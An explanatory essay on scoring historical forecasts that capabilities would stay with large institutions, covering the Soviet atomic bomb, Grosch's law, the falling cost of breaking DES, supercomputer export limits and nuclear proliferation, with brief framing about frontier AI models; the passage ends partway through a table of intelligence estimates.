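# How reliably have experts predicted that a capability would stay with large institutions

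## What these forecasts claim and how to score them

A concentration forecast is a prediction that a capability will stay with large institutions, such as governments, big companies or major laboratories, either permanently or for a stated time. In November 1945 Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a nation working in complete secrecy would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) had estimated that June that other nations might overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

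A spread forecast is the opposite prediction, that many people or small groups will soon have a capability. Experts have made both kinds of forecast about computers, code-breaking and, most recently, frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given date. A capability is a stated task that someone can do to a stated standard, such as trying every key of a cipher or writing a working software exploit. A small actor is an individual, a criminal group, a start-up or a university team.

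Governments have to act on such forecasts whether or not they are accurate. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how American choices about diplomacy, troop deployments and demobilisation depended on how long the atomic monopoly would last. If only a few companies can do something dangerous, a government can regulate those companies. If thousands of people will be able to do it in two years, the government should work on defences.

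### Creating, using and holding

People who say that an institution "has" a capability may mean that it can create the thing, that it can use it, or that it holds a copy nobody can withdraw. Forecasters often fail to distinguish these claims, and can be right about one but badly wrong about another.

In 1952, for example, IBM introduced the 701, its first production computer for scientific calculation, and rented it out. Customers could use a computer they had no hope of building, but IBM still owned it.

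The same division applies to AI models. Training a frontier model takes the resources of a very large company or a state. Almost anyone can use a closed model, but only through its developer's service, and the developer can monitor that use, refuse requests and cancel the account. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take back downloaded copies. So a student can have a model of a standard that only five companies in the world can create.

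People worried about who sets the pace of research care about who can create a capability. For fraud or sabotage, the important claims are about who can use it and, most of all, who can hold a copy, because the developer can't see what someone does with a private copy.

For the atomic bomb, unlike most technologies, the three claims amounted to the same thing. No government was going to rent or sell the Soviet Union a bomb, so it had to create one to use one, and Groves and the scientists could argue about creation alone.

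### Fixed cost and per-use cost

Creating a capability and using it are separate matters because they involve different kinds of cost. A fixed cost is paid once, however much use follows, while a per-use cost recurs every time. For an AI model, the fixed cost is the training cost, which covers producing the model, and the per-use cost is the usage cost (or inference cost), which covers running the finished model on a task.

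If something has a fixed cost *F* and a per-use cost *c*, an actor who creates it alone and uses it *n* times pays *F* + *nc*. A large institution that has already created it and sells *N* uses in all breaks even at a price of *c* + *F*/*N* per use, so a customer who buys *n* uses pays *n*(*c* + *F*/*N*). Compared with creating it alone, the customer saves *F*(1 − *n*/*N*), which is nearly all of *F* when *n* is a small share of *N*. Someone with a free copy pays only *nc*.

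IBM's planners estimated that the 701's design and prototype would cost $3 million and the whole programme three to four times that, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, which calls it the most expensive project in the company's history. A later IBM company history gives the rent as $12,000 to $18,000 a month, so a month's rent was between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the programme's estimated cost. IBM had doubled the rent it first planned because production costs ran over, and customers still paid.

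When a capability is expensive to develop but cheap to use, small actors can use it only if someone who has it sells access, publishes it or loses control of a copy. Some capabilities are also expensive to use. Each nuclear bomb consumes its fissile material, so a state that wants more bombs has to keep its plants running. Groves expected that running the American plants two years later would still cost 50 to 60 percent of what it cost in 1945.

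The fixed cost also falls for whoever comes second. Groves told the senators that the United States, which had taken three and a half years the first time, would need about two to do it again with what it now knew but without its experimental notes. In AI, the matching cost is the cost of training a model, at a later date, to a fixed earlier level of performance. A forecaster who concludes from the training cost of today's best model that no smaller developer will ever match it has confused the two costs.

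### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

Scoring a forecast requires a named forecaster, a date, a stated capability, a class of actor, and an event that would end the exclusivity. Groves's Senate testimony of 29 November 1945 supplies the first four, since he discussed "one nation" other than the United States producing a bomb. That nation's first test is the natural end point.

Many forecasts don't make clear what capability they mean. Gordin calls this "the problem of specification". Americans who gave the Soviets five years to get the bomb could mean five years to learn the basic method, get a reactor working, test a device, build a stockpile, or be able to strike American cities. Few said which, so people could say "five years" in 1945 and again in 1947 and 1949 with no sense of having been wrong.

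Anonymous forecasts are not much better. In September 1945 the acting Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, told President Truman in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* that the best-qualified experts expected the Soviet Union to take between four and twenty years to build an atomic bomb. This range combines the estimates of several experts who disagreed. The four-year estimate was almost exactly right and the twenty-year estimate was off by a factor of five, but nobody can tell from the memorandum which expert made which.

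The class of actor matters because exclusivity can end for one class and continue for another. The Soviet nuclear test is evidence about how well experts judged the barrier to building a bomb, but because the Soviet Union was a large state, the test is no evidence that a private group could have built one. Six decades after 1945 there were still only nine nuclear powers, all of them states, according to History News Network's *Why have predictions of nuclear proliferation proved to be exaggerated?*

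Conditions are the last complication. Groves's 15 to 20 years assumed complete secrecy. For a country that worked openly, with a great deal of help from the United States, England and Switzerland, he said five to seven. The Soviet project was secret, but it had help of an involuntary sort from spies inside the American one, so it is arguable which estimate applies. The sensible course is to score both and see whether the verdict changes. (Groves himself later abandoned the shorter estimate: in 1948, War on the Rocks reports, he wrote that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even with complete American blueprints in hand.)

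### The duration ratio

The duration ratio is how long a forecaster expected a capability to stay exclusive, divided by how long it did. A ratio above 1 means the capability spread sooner than forecast, and a ratio below 1 means it spread later. Both durations start on the day of the forecast unless the forecaster named another start. Franck and his colleagues named the first demonstration of the weapon, so for their forecast both start with the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

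| Forecast | Expected time to a rival's bomb | Actual time | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | 3 to 4 years | 4.1 years | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Groves to the House, 9 October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 3.9 years | 1.3 to 5.1 |
| Groves to the Senate, 29 November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | 3.75 years | 4.0 to 5.3 |
| CIA, 20 September 1948 | 1.8 years at the earliest, 4.8 probably | 0.9 years | 1.9 to 5.1 |

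The ratio can make a small error look large when a forecast comes shortly before the event, because it divides by a small number. The CIA and Groves have nearly the same ratio at the top of their ranges, yet the CIA's probable date was off by less than four years and Groves's by about sixteen. The CIA made its forecast only eleven months before the test. Measuring from Hiroshima instead lowers the ratio for the CIA's probable date to 1.9, which fits the historian Houghton's judgement that the Soviet bomb came in half the time American intelligence had predicted. Starting from the date of the forecast is still the better convention, because later forecasters know more and should do better, but the error in years should appear beside the ratio.

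Four verdicts are possible. If the ratio is above about 1.5, the capability spread sooner than forecast. Between two-thirds and 1.5, the forecast was about right. Below two-thirds, the capability spread later than forecast or not at all. If one of the five requirements is missing, the forecast cannot be scored. The cut-offs are a matter of judgment, but moving them a little would not change the verdict on Groves's Senate estimate. Even for a country with plenty of help, which he thought more likely to need seven years than five, the ratio is 1.9. His October range is harder to judge, because its low end assumed an all-out effort that disregarded security, and the Soviets made an all-out effort while maintaining security. The middle of that range gives a ratio of 3.2, so the verdict is "sooner", with a note that the low end was close.

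Often the exclusivity has not ended, so the denominator is still growing and the time elapsed so far gives a ceiling on the ratio. Suppose someone in 1945 had forecast that only states would be able to build atomic bombs for the next 20 years. No private group has built one in 81 years, so the ratio is already below 0.25, and the verdict is "later or not at all" whatever happens next. Suppose instead that someone in 2024 forecast that a certain AI capability would stay with large laboratories for ten years, and it is still exclusive to them. After two years the ratio could be anything below 5, so it is too early for a verdict. A forecast that a capability will stay exclusive for good has no finite ratio. It fails when the exclusivity ends, and until then one can only report how long it has held.

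Secrecy has the opposite effect. A criminal group that can break a cipher has good reason to hide it, so exclusivity ended no later than the date outsiders found out, and the ratio calculated from that date is a minimum.

### The selection problem

A collection of old forecasts drawn from memory, or from books of bad predictions, will contain mostly mistakes, because people rarely repeat the story of an expert who correctly said that a hard thing would stay hard. Some of the mistaken quotes are also fake. Ed Bott's *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005) quotes the journalist Kevin Maney, who checked about half a dozen sayings popular in the technology industry and found one of them genuine.

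The best known of these forecasts is "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers", which writers usually credit to Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, in 1943. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) reports that no speech or document of Watson's contains the line, and traces it to 1986. In *Our Daily Bleg*, Fred Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, reports that the earliest record he found was a 1981 collection of misguided predictions, 38 years after Watson supposedly said it. The IEEE Computer Society's biography of Watson calls the quotation "probably apocryphal".

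IBM believes the Watson line is a garbled version of a remark by Watson's son, though no one has shown how the one turned into the other. Thomas Watson Jr. told stockholders on 28 April 1953 that the company had taken a paper plan for the 701 to some 20 organisations, expecting orders for five machines, and had come home with orders for 18. Two of his planners had thought they could place thirty. If IBM is right, the famous blunder began as an estimate of sales for one model on one trip, and Watson Jr. was reporting that the estimate had been too low. None of this is a forecast about who would be able to have a computer, so the Watson line cannot be scored.

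The forecast attributed to Watson does resemble things that people really thought. Sciencebase cites Sir Charles Darwin, the director of Britain's National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, who suggested in 1946 that one machine might serve the whole country. Landau, an engineer writing to a mailing list for students of American speech, suggested a 1951 story that the physicist Douglas Hartree used to tell against himself, but did not know whether it was connected to Watson. A scorer should use Darwin's forecast rather than the one attributed to Watson.

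The evidence for Ken Olsen's remark is less clear. Olsen, who founded the leading minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), is supposed to have told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977 that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer at home. Shapiro (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, could find no record of it from around 1977, including in *Time* magazine, where many people say it appeared. Replying under the same title, Garson O'Toole (2016) traced the line to a 1984 book of experts' errors, whose footnote cites a 1982 interview with David Ahl. Ahl had wanted DEC to market a personal computer, but the plan failed because Olsen did not support it. In another 1984 account that draws on Ahl's memory, Olsen says much the same thing at a company meeting rather than to the World Future Society.

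Olsen later said that he had used computers at home almost from the start, and that he had objected to a central computer running every detail of domestic life, down to logging what people took from the refrigerator. Snopes accepts this and classes the usual story as a legend. But Olsen gave that explanation long after the event, when he had good reason to prefer it, and the main witness against his account had a grievance. This forecast cannot be scored either, because its exact wording is lost and even the popular version is about what people would want rather than what they could get. O'Toole also found what looks like a better candidate for scoring, a *Business Week* report from about 1983 in which Olsen predicted that "the personal computer will fall flat on its face in business", but he had seen only a search-engine snippet and said that the report needed checking on paper.

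Genuine forecasters get misquoted too. Soon after the war, Time's *World War III Preview* reported that Groves had told senators the Russians would need 20 to 60 years to build an atomic bomb. In the transcript he said 15 to 20, then added that he might be wrong in the other direction and the true figure might be nearer 40 or 50. Even an accurate quotation can mislead, because Groves gave several estimates. Within about two months of 1945 he told the War Department seven to ten years on a normal peacetime footing, the House five to 20, and the Senate 15 to 20, and a writer who wants to make him look foolish will quote the last.

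Wrong forecasts that a capability will spread attract less criticism than wrong forecasts that it will stay with large institutions. In 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, told his colleagues that atomic bombs "will be universal if people wish to make them universal". The "if" makes this impossible to score. But the belief that grew out of it, that proliferation was only a matter of time, has held up poorly so far, and it seldom appears in lists of mistaken expert predictions.

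In a 2004 paper, whose abstract appears in IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho read what people published about the prospects for computers between the mid-1940s and 1964, instead of relying on the famous quotations. They concluded that experts had underestimated computers only before 1950. After that expectations soared, and sales happened to soar too. They open with the Watson quotation and conclude that it is a misleading guide to what experts thought. The same method works for any other capability if the scorer starts from documents of the time and counts every forecast in them that meets the five requirements, including the unremarkable ones that came true.

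## Forecasts based on the price of computing

For about thirty years, people who expected computing to stay with large institutions had a good argument that big computers were better value than small ones. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes a 1953 paper by Herbert Grosch, an early American computing specialist. Grosch wrote that a multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while a big electronic machine could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. He believed that, as a general rule, savings grew only as the square root of speed, so calculating ten times as cheaply required a machine a hundred times as fast.

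### Grosch's law

Under Grosch's law, a computer's performance rises with the square of its price. If a $1 million machine does a million operations a second, a $10 million machine does 100 million. Ten companies that each buy a $1 million machine have ten million operations a second between them. If they pool their money and buy one $10 million machine, they have 100 million, so each gets ten times as much computing for the same money. The evidence of the time supported Grosch. Shape of Code reports that when Kenneth Knight fitted a curve to the speed and cost of computers from 1953 to 1961, he got an exponent close to Grosch's.

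Under this law, every company that joins a pool makes computing cheaper for the rest, so pooling has no natural stopping point. The cheapest arrangement for a whole country is a few giant machines, or even one, with everybody else renting time over a wire. Such a public utility would sell calculation the way a power company sells electricity, and small actors could use a computer but never own one.

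Forecasters also had to guess how much calculation people would want. Around 1950 the physicist Douglas Hartree thought Britain would need only three computers. The fullest account of his remark is a visitor's recollection, reproduced on the personal website Aldermary. Hartree told the visitor that three computers then under construction in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do every calculation the country would ever need. Nobody else, he said, "would ever need machines of their own" or be able to afford them. LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* dates the remark to 1950 and words it differently. In that version the three machines already exist, and Hartree adds, "I suppose there ought to be one in Scotland, but that's about all."

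Both versions of Hartree's forecast are later recollections, and only one mentions money. But they agree in substance, and Hartree reportedly used to tell the story against himself, so he probably did say something like it. The forecast was wrong in either wording. The catering company Lyons developed LEO, a commercial version of the Cambridge machine and the first computer used for business.

Physics Today's *Douglas Hartree* records that in 1946 Hartree called the implications of the computer Alan Turing had designed for the Teddington laboratory "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation", because it would make one human activity a thousand times faster. Three machines that fast would have been plenty if the amount of calculation had stayed the same. Hartree misjudged that amount, which grew enormously as calculation got cheaper.

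Grosch's law lasted until the microprocessor, a complete processor on a single chip. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) gives the chip prices estimated by experts at a US National Bureau of Standards workshop in August 1976. They thought a chip would cost $100 at volumes under 100,000 a year, $25 at 100,000 a year, and $10 at a million a year. Economies of scale now came from making many copies of a chip instead of from building a big machine, so someone buying one small computer benefited from every other sale of the same chip. A Motorola engineer pointed out a chart of the price of computing on which a new microprocessor was orders of magnitude below the curve. A director of the mainframe maker Burroughs expected one of the largest processors to fit on a chip by 1981, and asked where a computer company's income would come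 from once its biggest machine fitted on a $10 chip.

Economists of computing took a few more years to agree that Grosch's law no longer held. Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) concludes that the law still held among computers of similar size, but not between mainframes, minicomputers and microcomputers. *Economies of scale in computing: Grosch's law revisited* covers the same decade and concludes that no economies of scale were left. By the early 1990s microprocessors had replaced the older kinds of machine.

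Grosch still defended his law about a quarter of a century after stating it. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he argued that a $5,000 desktop computer was not a useful system until its owner had added disks, more memory, printers and software, which used up the savings. His argument was reasonable for offices, but some tasks, such as searching for the key to a cipher, need hardly any disks, printing or software.

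### The price of breaking DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was a cipher that the US government proposed in 1975 and adopted in January 1977 to protect its unclassified data. Its 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who has a piece of text in both plain and encrypted form can try keys until one turns the plain text into the encrypted text, which on average takes half the possible keys. Each key can be tested independently, so a million chips can search a million times as fast as one.

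In 1975 Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer at Stanford, noticed that the number of DES keys was "on the small side". Diffie (1998) recalled in his *Foreword* to a book on the subject that he first guessed a machine to break DES in a week would cost $650 million. He and his colleague Martin Hellman then lowered the estimate to $20 million for a machine that would take a day. Their design had a million chips at $10 each, and the power supplies, cabinets and control circuits would cost another $10 million. Each chip would try a key every microsecond, so the machine would try a trillion keys a second. It would take 20 hours to try them all and ten hours on average to find the right one. Over five years of use, the machine would cost about $5,000 per key found.

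In June 1977, when Diffie and Hellman published their design for a machine to find DES keys, only a large intelligence agency could have built one in secret. But the cost of computation was falling tenfold every five years, so they forecast that within ten years the machine would cost $200,000 and finding a key would cost $50.

The bureau had chosen this machine as the test case for its 1976 workshop, and Diffie went there to defend it. The engineers did not think he could have chips that were fast, dense, cool and cheap at the same time. Meissner records the view that only RCA could make the fast type of chip in such numbers, and not for another four or five years. A customer placing a single order for a million chips would pay $50 to $100 each, because the $10 price assumed years of steady production. The workshop estimated that its own version of the million-chip machine would cost $72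 million, be ready in 1990 and have a 10 to 20 percent chance of working. Its summary for the government forecast a cost of several tens of millions of dollars and no machine before 1990.

A second workshop met in September to discuss the mathematics of the cipher. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that one participant put the cost at $200 million and said that such a machine would never be built. Others said that the cost would fall tenfold every five years. Participants generally responded that the key was good enough anyway for money transfers and business secrets, and they favoured adopting the standard.

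The two sides were arguing about the price in 1976, but how fast prices were falling mattered more. If prices fall tenfold every five years, even a tenfold disagreement about the starting price changes the date when a machine reaches a given price by only five years, and a cipher standard can easily be in use for twenty. One of the bureau's own experts, Henry McDonald of Bell Laboratories, did take the rate of improvement into account. He described a machine with about $1 million of ordinary parts ($4 million with development and everything else) that would need nine years to try every key. He said that speed relative to power consumption was improving tenfold every four years, so in about eight years a machine like it would need about a month. His remark is in the body of the report but not in the summary.

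A design from the mid-1980s came close to McDonald's figure, with a $1 million machine that would need at most four weeks to find a key. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1993) then specified a machine down to the individual logic gates. Wiener, an engineer at the Canadian firm Bell-Northern Research, designed a chip that worked on 16 keys at once, each at a different stage, and finished one on every tick of its clock. Each chip would cost $10.50 and try 50 million keys a second. A $1 million machine would hold 57,600 of them and find a key in three and a half hours on average. Designing the machine would take three people ten months and cost another $500,000. If breaking DES had ever been something only large governments could do, Wiener wrote, "it is clearly no longer true". He had no plans to build the machine, and nobody else is publicly known to have built it.

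Meanwhile, American officials told Congress that a brute-force search was impractical even for them. In June 1997 volunteers on the internet broke one DES message to win a prize from the security company RSA. The deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a House committee that this had taken 78,000 computers 96 days, and that "There is no brute force solution for law enforcement." In March 1998 a Justice Department official gave the Senate a figure of 14,000 Pentium-level computers for four months, and said that the FBI plainly did not have such resources.

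The numbers were for the wrong method, because DES is slow in software and fast in hardware. In *Efficient DES Key Search An Update*, Wiener (1997) calculated that 21 up-to-date versions of his chip would match the combined speed of all the volunteers' computers, and estimated that a $1 million machine would by then take 35 minutes to find a key.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that was fighting the government's export controls on encryption, decided to settle the matter by building a machine. EFF's *Overview* of the project gives a budget of $210,000, with $80,000 for labour and $130,000 for materials. Fewer than ten people worked on it, all part-time, and finished in about eighteen months. An ordinary personal computer controlled 1,536 custom chips on boards in recycled workstation cabinets. The machine was designed to test 92 billion keys a second, so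 an average search would take four and a half days. EFF announced that the machine, which cost less than $250,000, tested 88 billion keys a second in its first public test, in July 1998, and found the key to a new RSA challenge in 56 hours. Six months later, the machine and internet volunteers together found another in under 23 hours, according to EFF (1999).

WordDisk's *Deep Crack* reports that in 2012 an online service began letting members of the public recover a DES key in about a day, so small actors no longer needed their own machine to do it.

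### Putting the machines on the same footing

The machines priced above run at very different speeds, so comparing their prices directly is misleading. The EFF machine cost about a hundredth of what Diffie and Hellman had estimated, but it was eleven times slower than their design. The last column of the table gives the price of each machine with its hardware scaled to try a trillion keys a second, the speed of the 1977 design, and its design cost unchanged.

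| Machine | Price and average search time as quoted | Price at a trillion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977, on paper | $20 million, 10 hours | $20 million |
| Bureau workshop, on paper, for 1990 | $72 million, 10 hours | $72 million |
| Mid-1980s design, on paper | $1 million, 2 weeks | $34 million |
| Wiener, 1993, on paper | $1 million plus $500,000 for design, 3.5 hours | $850,000 |
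| Wiener, 1997, on paper | $1 million plus up to $500,000 for design, 35 minutes | up to $560,000 |
| EFF, 1998, built | $130,000 plus $80,000 for labour, 4.5 days | $1.5 million |

The EFF machine's hardware cost about four times as much per key as Wiener's 1993 design. But at the speed EFF wanted, Wiener's approach would have needed $500,000 of design work on top of about $32,000 of hardware, more than twice EFF's whole budget. A small group could afford the machine because it found a cheap way to design one and accepted a slow search.

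The time a price barrier lasts follows from three numbers. If something costs *C* today and its price halves every *h* years, then after *t* years it costs *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*). Setting that equal to a budget *B* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C*/*B*)

A price that falls tenfold every five years halves about every 1.5 years. Diffie and Hellman started from a cost *C* of $20 million and named a future price of $200,000. That is a hundredfold drop, or 6.6 halvings, so the time *t* is ten years and the date is 1987.

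Their estimate of the halving time was good. Wiener judged that the same money bought six times the speed after about four and a half years, which means the price halved every 1.7 years. But their starting price was probably much too low. At Wiener's rate, the hardware in his 1993 design would have cost around $300 million in 1976 for a speed of a trillion keys a second. This calculation is crude, since the rate comes from two designs by one engineer, but it suggests that the participant who said $200 million estimated the price fairly well and did not foresee how it would fall. If he had put his own figure into the formula with a halving time of 1.5 years, he would have forecast a $200,000 machine in 15 years, or 1991. Wiener's designs imply that the hardware price fell to $200,000 in about 1995, excluding design costs.

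Diffie and Hellman expected the $200,000 machine after ten years and EFF built one after 21, which is a duration ratio of 0.5 and an error of eleven years. Their forecast therefore counts as "later than forecast", more so because the EFF machine was slower than the one they described. Robert Jueneman, another cryptographer, was further out. By Diffie's account, he predicted in 1981 that by 1985 half a million dollars would buy a machine that found a key every hour, and Wiener's figures put that at about 1997. The forecast of "never" was wrong. The bureau's date of "not before 1990" may well have been right for the machine it had in mind, although nobody outside the NSA knows, and EFF guessed that the agency was by then on its fourth or fifth generation of such machines. But by 1993 the price was about a hundredth of the bureau's figure.

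McDonald made the best forecast. If his machine had kept improving tenfold every four years until 1993, about $1 million of hardware would have tried every key in roughly four hours, compared with seven for Wiener's design. Diffie and Hellman were too optimistic about chips that did not exist yet, and the bureau assumed that a machine could not be built without them. McDonald avoided both errors by starting with parts that anyone could buy in 1976.

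### Export limits on supercomputers

The US government also tried to keep fast computers out of certain countries by requiring an export licence for any machine above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Setting such a limit implies a forecast that those countries cannot get equally fast machines some other way.

In 1993 President Clinton ordered periodic reviews of the export limits, and the government turned to researchers at Stanford for evidence. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) tested three assumptions behind the controls: that some military work needed such machines, that hostile countries could do that work, and that features of the machines made control practical. It found that the government could not effectively control some computers at all, and set out where the limits of control lay. In January 1996 the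 government raised the limit for most licence-free exports from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. In 1997 American machines were reported to have reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese sites with possible military links.

The new limit did not last. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer did a follow-up study for the government on whether the same assumptions still held and where a new limit could be set. When the Commerce Department released the study, it said the technology was changing "at an astounding rate". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security later acknowledged that widely available systems "have more than exceeded our 1995 control levels". By February 2000 the President had revised the rules four times in about seven years. In December 2003 the limit rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in one step, according to the bureau's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

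The limit rose 95-fold from January 1996 to December 2003, doubling about every 1.2 years. The halving-time formula also works with speeds in place of prices. If officials set a limit at four times the speed of the computers that ordinary shops sell, and that speed doubles every 1.2 years, shop computers will reach the limit in about two and a half years. A limit meant to last ten years would have to start at about 300 times their speed, where it would cover hardly any machines.

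The Stanford researchers were right that a fixed speed limit would become outdated, and their work gave officials a reason to keep updating it. No duration ratio can be calculated for the limits because the government never said how long it expected each to last. A limit on single machines also could do little about buyers who joined several together. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, Fergusson (2006) described a high-performance computer to Congress as either one machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers.

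### When a price barrier holds

A forecast that a capability will stay with large institutions fails when it rests only on a price, the price is falling steadily, and the task stays the same. A forecaster who says that something is out of reach because it costs $20 million is saying that it is out of reach for *t* years, and ought to work out *t*. The formula also applies to AI training, where the price of reaching a fixed standard has been falling, but only for as long as the halving time holds. *Measuring Moore's Law* describes microprocessor performance gains that "fell off dramatically" after 2000, which is a warning against projecting the rates of the 1990s much further. An error in the cost *C* adds or removes a few years, whereas an error in the halving time *h* stretches or shrinks the whole forecast.

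The barrier lasts longer if the task starts far out of reach. Each extra bit in a cipher key doubles the work of searching for it, so it protects the key for one more halving of the price of computing. Wiener calculated that a $10 million machine would still need only 3.7 days to search for a 64-bit key, which is eight bits longer than a DES key. But a 128-bit key has 72 more bits than a DES key, which at a halving every 1.7 years is over 120 years of protection from this kind of search. In 1996 a group of cryptographers that included Diffie and Wiener recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 for secrets that had to last twenty years, according to EFF. The 15 extra bits allowed for 15 halvings in 20 years, a cautious rate of one every 16 months.

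Large institutions also keep a capability if the standard for it keeps rising. They still own the fastest computers in the world, and a forecast that they would has always held, because the standard for "fastest" rises as new machines are built. Hartree and the export officials were concerned with fixed amounts of computing, which ordinary buyers soon had.

Finally, something can be affordable for years before a small actor does it. EFF's engineers said that their DES machine used ordinary ideas, and that people could have built similar machines five or ten years earlier if they had accepted a slower search or a higher price. The formula gives the date when money is no longer the obstacle, but the machine came some years later because someone still had to be motivated enough to spend eighteen months building it.

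## Forecasts based on materials, factories and skilled labour

Anyone with enough money could order the chips for a machine to break DES, but in 1945 nobody could order the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that makes an atomic bomb explode. A country that wanted either material had to find uranium ore, build an industry to process it and train people to run the plants. Experts who expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last were counting on these obstacles.

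### Why Groves expected a long monopoly

According to Gordin, Groves estimated for the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need three years to learn the science and five years of major effort to solve the industrial problems. Groves was an engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, and he thought the plants would be much harder to copy than the physics.

The companies that had built the plants encouraged him. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a call in May 1945 to G. W. Read of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford. DuPont had also built an ammonia plant in Moscow, where Read said the mechanics had let machinery "pound itself to death". He did not think the Soviets would live long enough to build a plant like Hanford, even with the blueprints.

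On 1 June four executives spoke to the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had formed to advise on atomic policy. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, said that 10,000 to 15,000 other companies had helped with Hanford. He thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build such a plant if they already had the basic plans. James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that they could make precise enough equipment. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought they would need at least three years to get a different type of plant fully working, with help from captured Germans. James Rafferty of Union Carbide said that a plant like his company's would take them at least ten years to build without knowledge that only the Americans had.

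According to the Department of Energy, the committee came to believe that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production facilities. Groves heard the same evidence and kept his estimate of twenty years. He also knew, as most other forecasters did not, that an organisation under his control had cornered 97 percent of the world's known uranium. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, when it was used mainly as a yellow pigment, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful.

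### Why others expected a short one

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the US government's wartime research, estimated in autumn 1944 that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years. They were then arguing for an international body with free access to every country's atomic laboratories and plants, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The Soviet test came almost five years later, so their forecast's duration ratio is between 0.6 and 0.8.

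Several physicists were nearly as close, though their forecasts were too long. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years, a ratio of 1.6. In 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz considered several countries' motives, scientists, industry and uranium, and concluded that a rival could have a bomb in five years, a ratio of about 1.5. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and knew how good they were.

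Gordin found that people with more access to secrets generally predicted a later date for the first Soviet bomb and were less accurate. In 1948 Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago, expected the Soviets to need at least four more years to build a bomb and said he would not be surprised if they had none before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come". Six years later he admitted at a government hearing that this had been a bad guess.

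Groves was right about what would hold the Soviets back. Gordin writes that a shortage of uranium and the ruin of Soviet industry slowed the project more than the physics did. But Stalin could put the bomb ahead of the needs of a hungry population and take whole factories from occupied Europe. His spies also supplied some of the knowledge that Rafferty had assumed the Soviets would lack. Groves, who knew more about the spying than other forecasters, seems to have left it out of his estimate.

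Carpenter's estimate was the most accurate of these, although it was for a plant rather than a bomb. The Soviets tested a bomb four years and three months after he spoke, which required a plant to be running first. He had assumed they would have the basic plans, and to some extent they did.

### Forecasts that the bomb would spread

After 1949 forecasters began to make the opposite mistake. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, compared about sixty years of forecasts with what happened, using declassified American intelligence estimates and English-language books and articles. He found that forecasters had greatly exaggerated how many countries would build nuclear weapons, independent experts more so than the intelligence agencies. The agencies were poor at predicting dates, but every country that built a bomb had been named in at least one earlier forecast.

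Most of the forecasters never explained how they reached their conclusions. The one exception Yusuf found was the National Planning Association, an American research group. In 1960 it used measures of industry and technology to identify 12 countries that could make a few bombs within five years. Of those, only France, China and India ever made any. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton suggested that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995, which Yusuf regards as little more than conjecture.

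President Kennedy made the best-known forecast at a news conference on 21 March 1963. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes him as "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then said he saw a possibility of as many as 25 in the 1970s.

A month earlier the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had sent Kennedy a more careful document. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces its table, which lists how soon each country could carry out a first test and, separately, how motivated it was to do so. Canada could have tested a bomb in one to two years but had "very low" motivation. Japan could have tested one in five to six years, and its motivation was also very low unless China built a bomb. McNamara thought that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Kennedy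 gave the public a larger number and left out motivation.

By 1970 five countries had tested a bomb, and Israel had probably built one without a test. North Korea, the tenth country to build its own, first tested in 2006. Kennedy said only that there might be ten by 1970, but if that is treated as a forecast, he expected it in seven years and it took more than 43, a duration ratio of about 0.2. South Africa had dismantled its six bombs by 2006, so there have never been ten countries with self-built weapons at the same time. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear states, with about 12,187 warheads between them.

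The intelligence agencies made mistakes in both directions. The table gives some of the estimates that Yusuf collected, with ratios worked out from calendar years.

| Estimate | First test expected | First test | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, made in 1957 | after 1967 | 1964 | above 1.4 |
| China, made in 1960 | 1962 to 1964 | 1964 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
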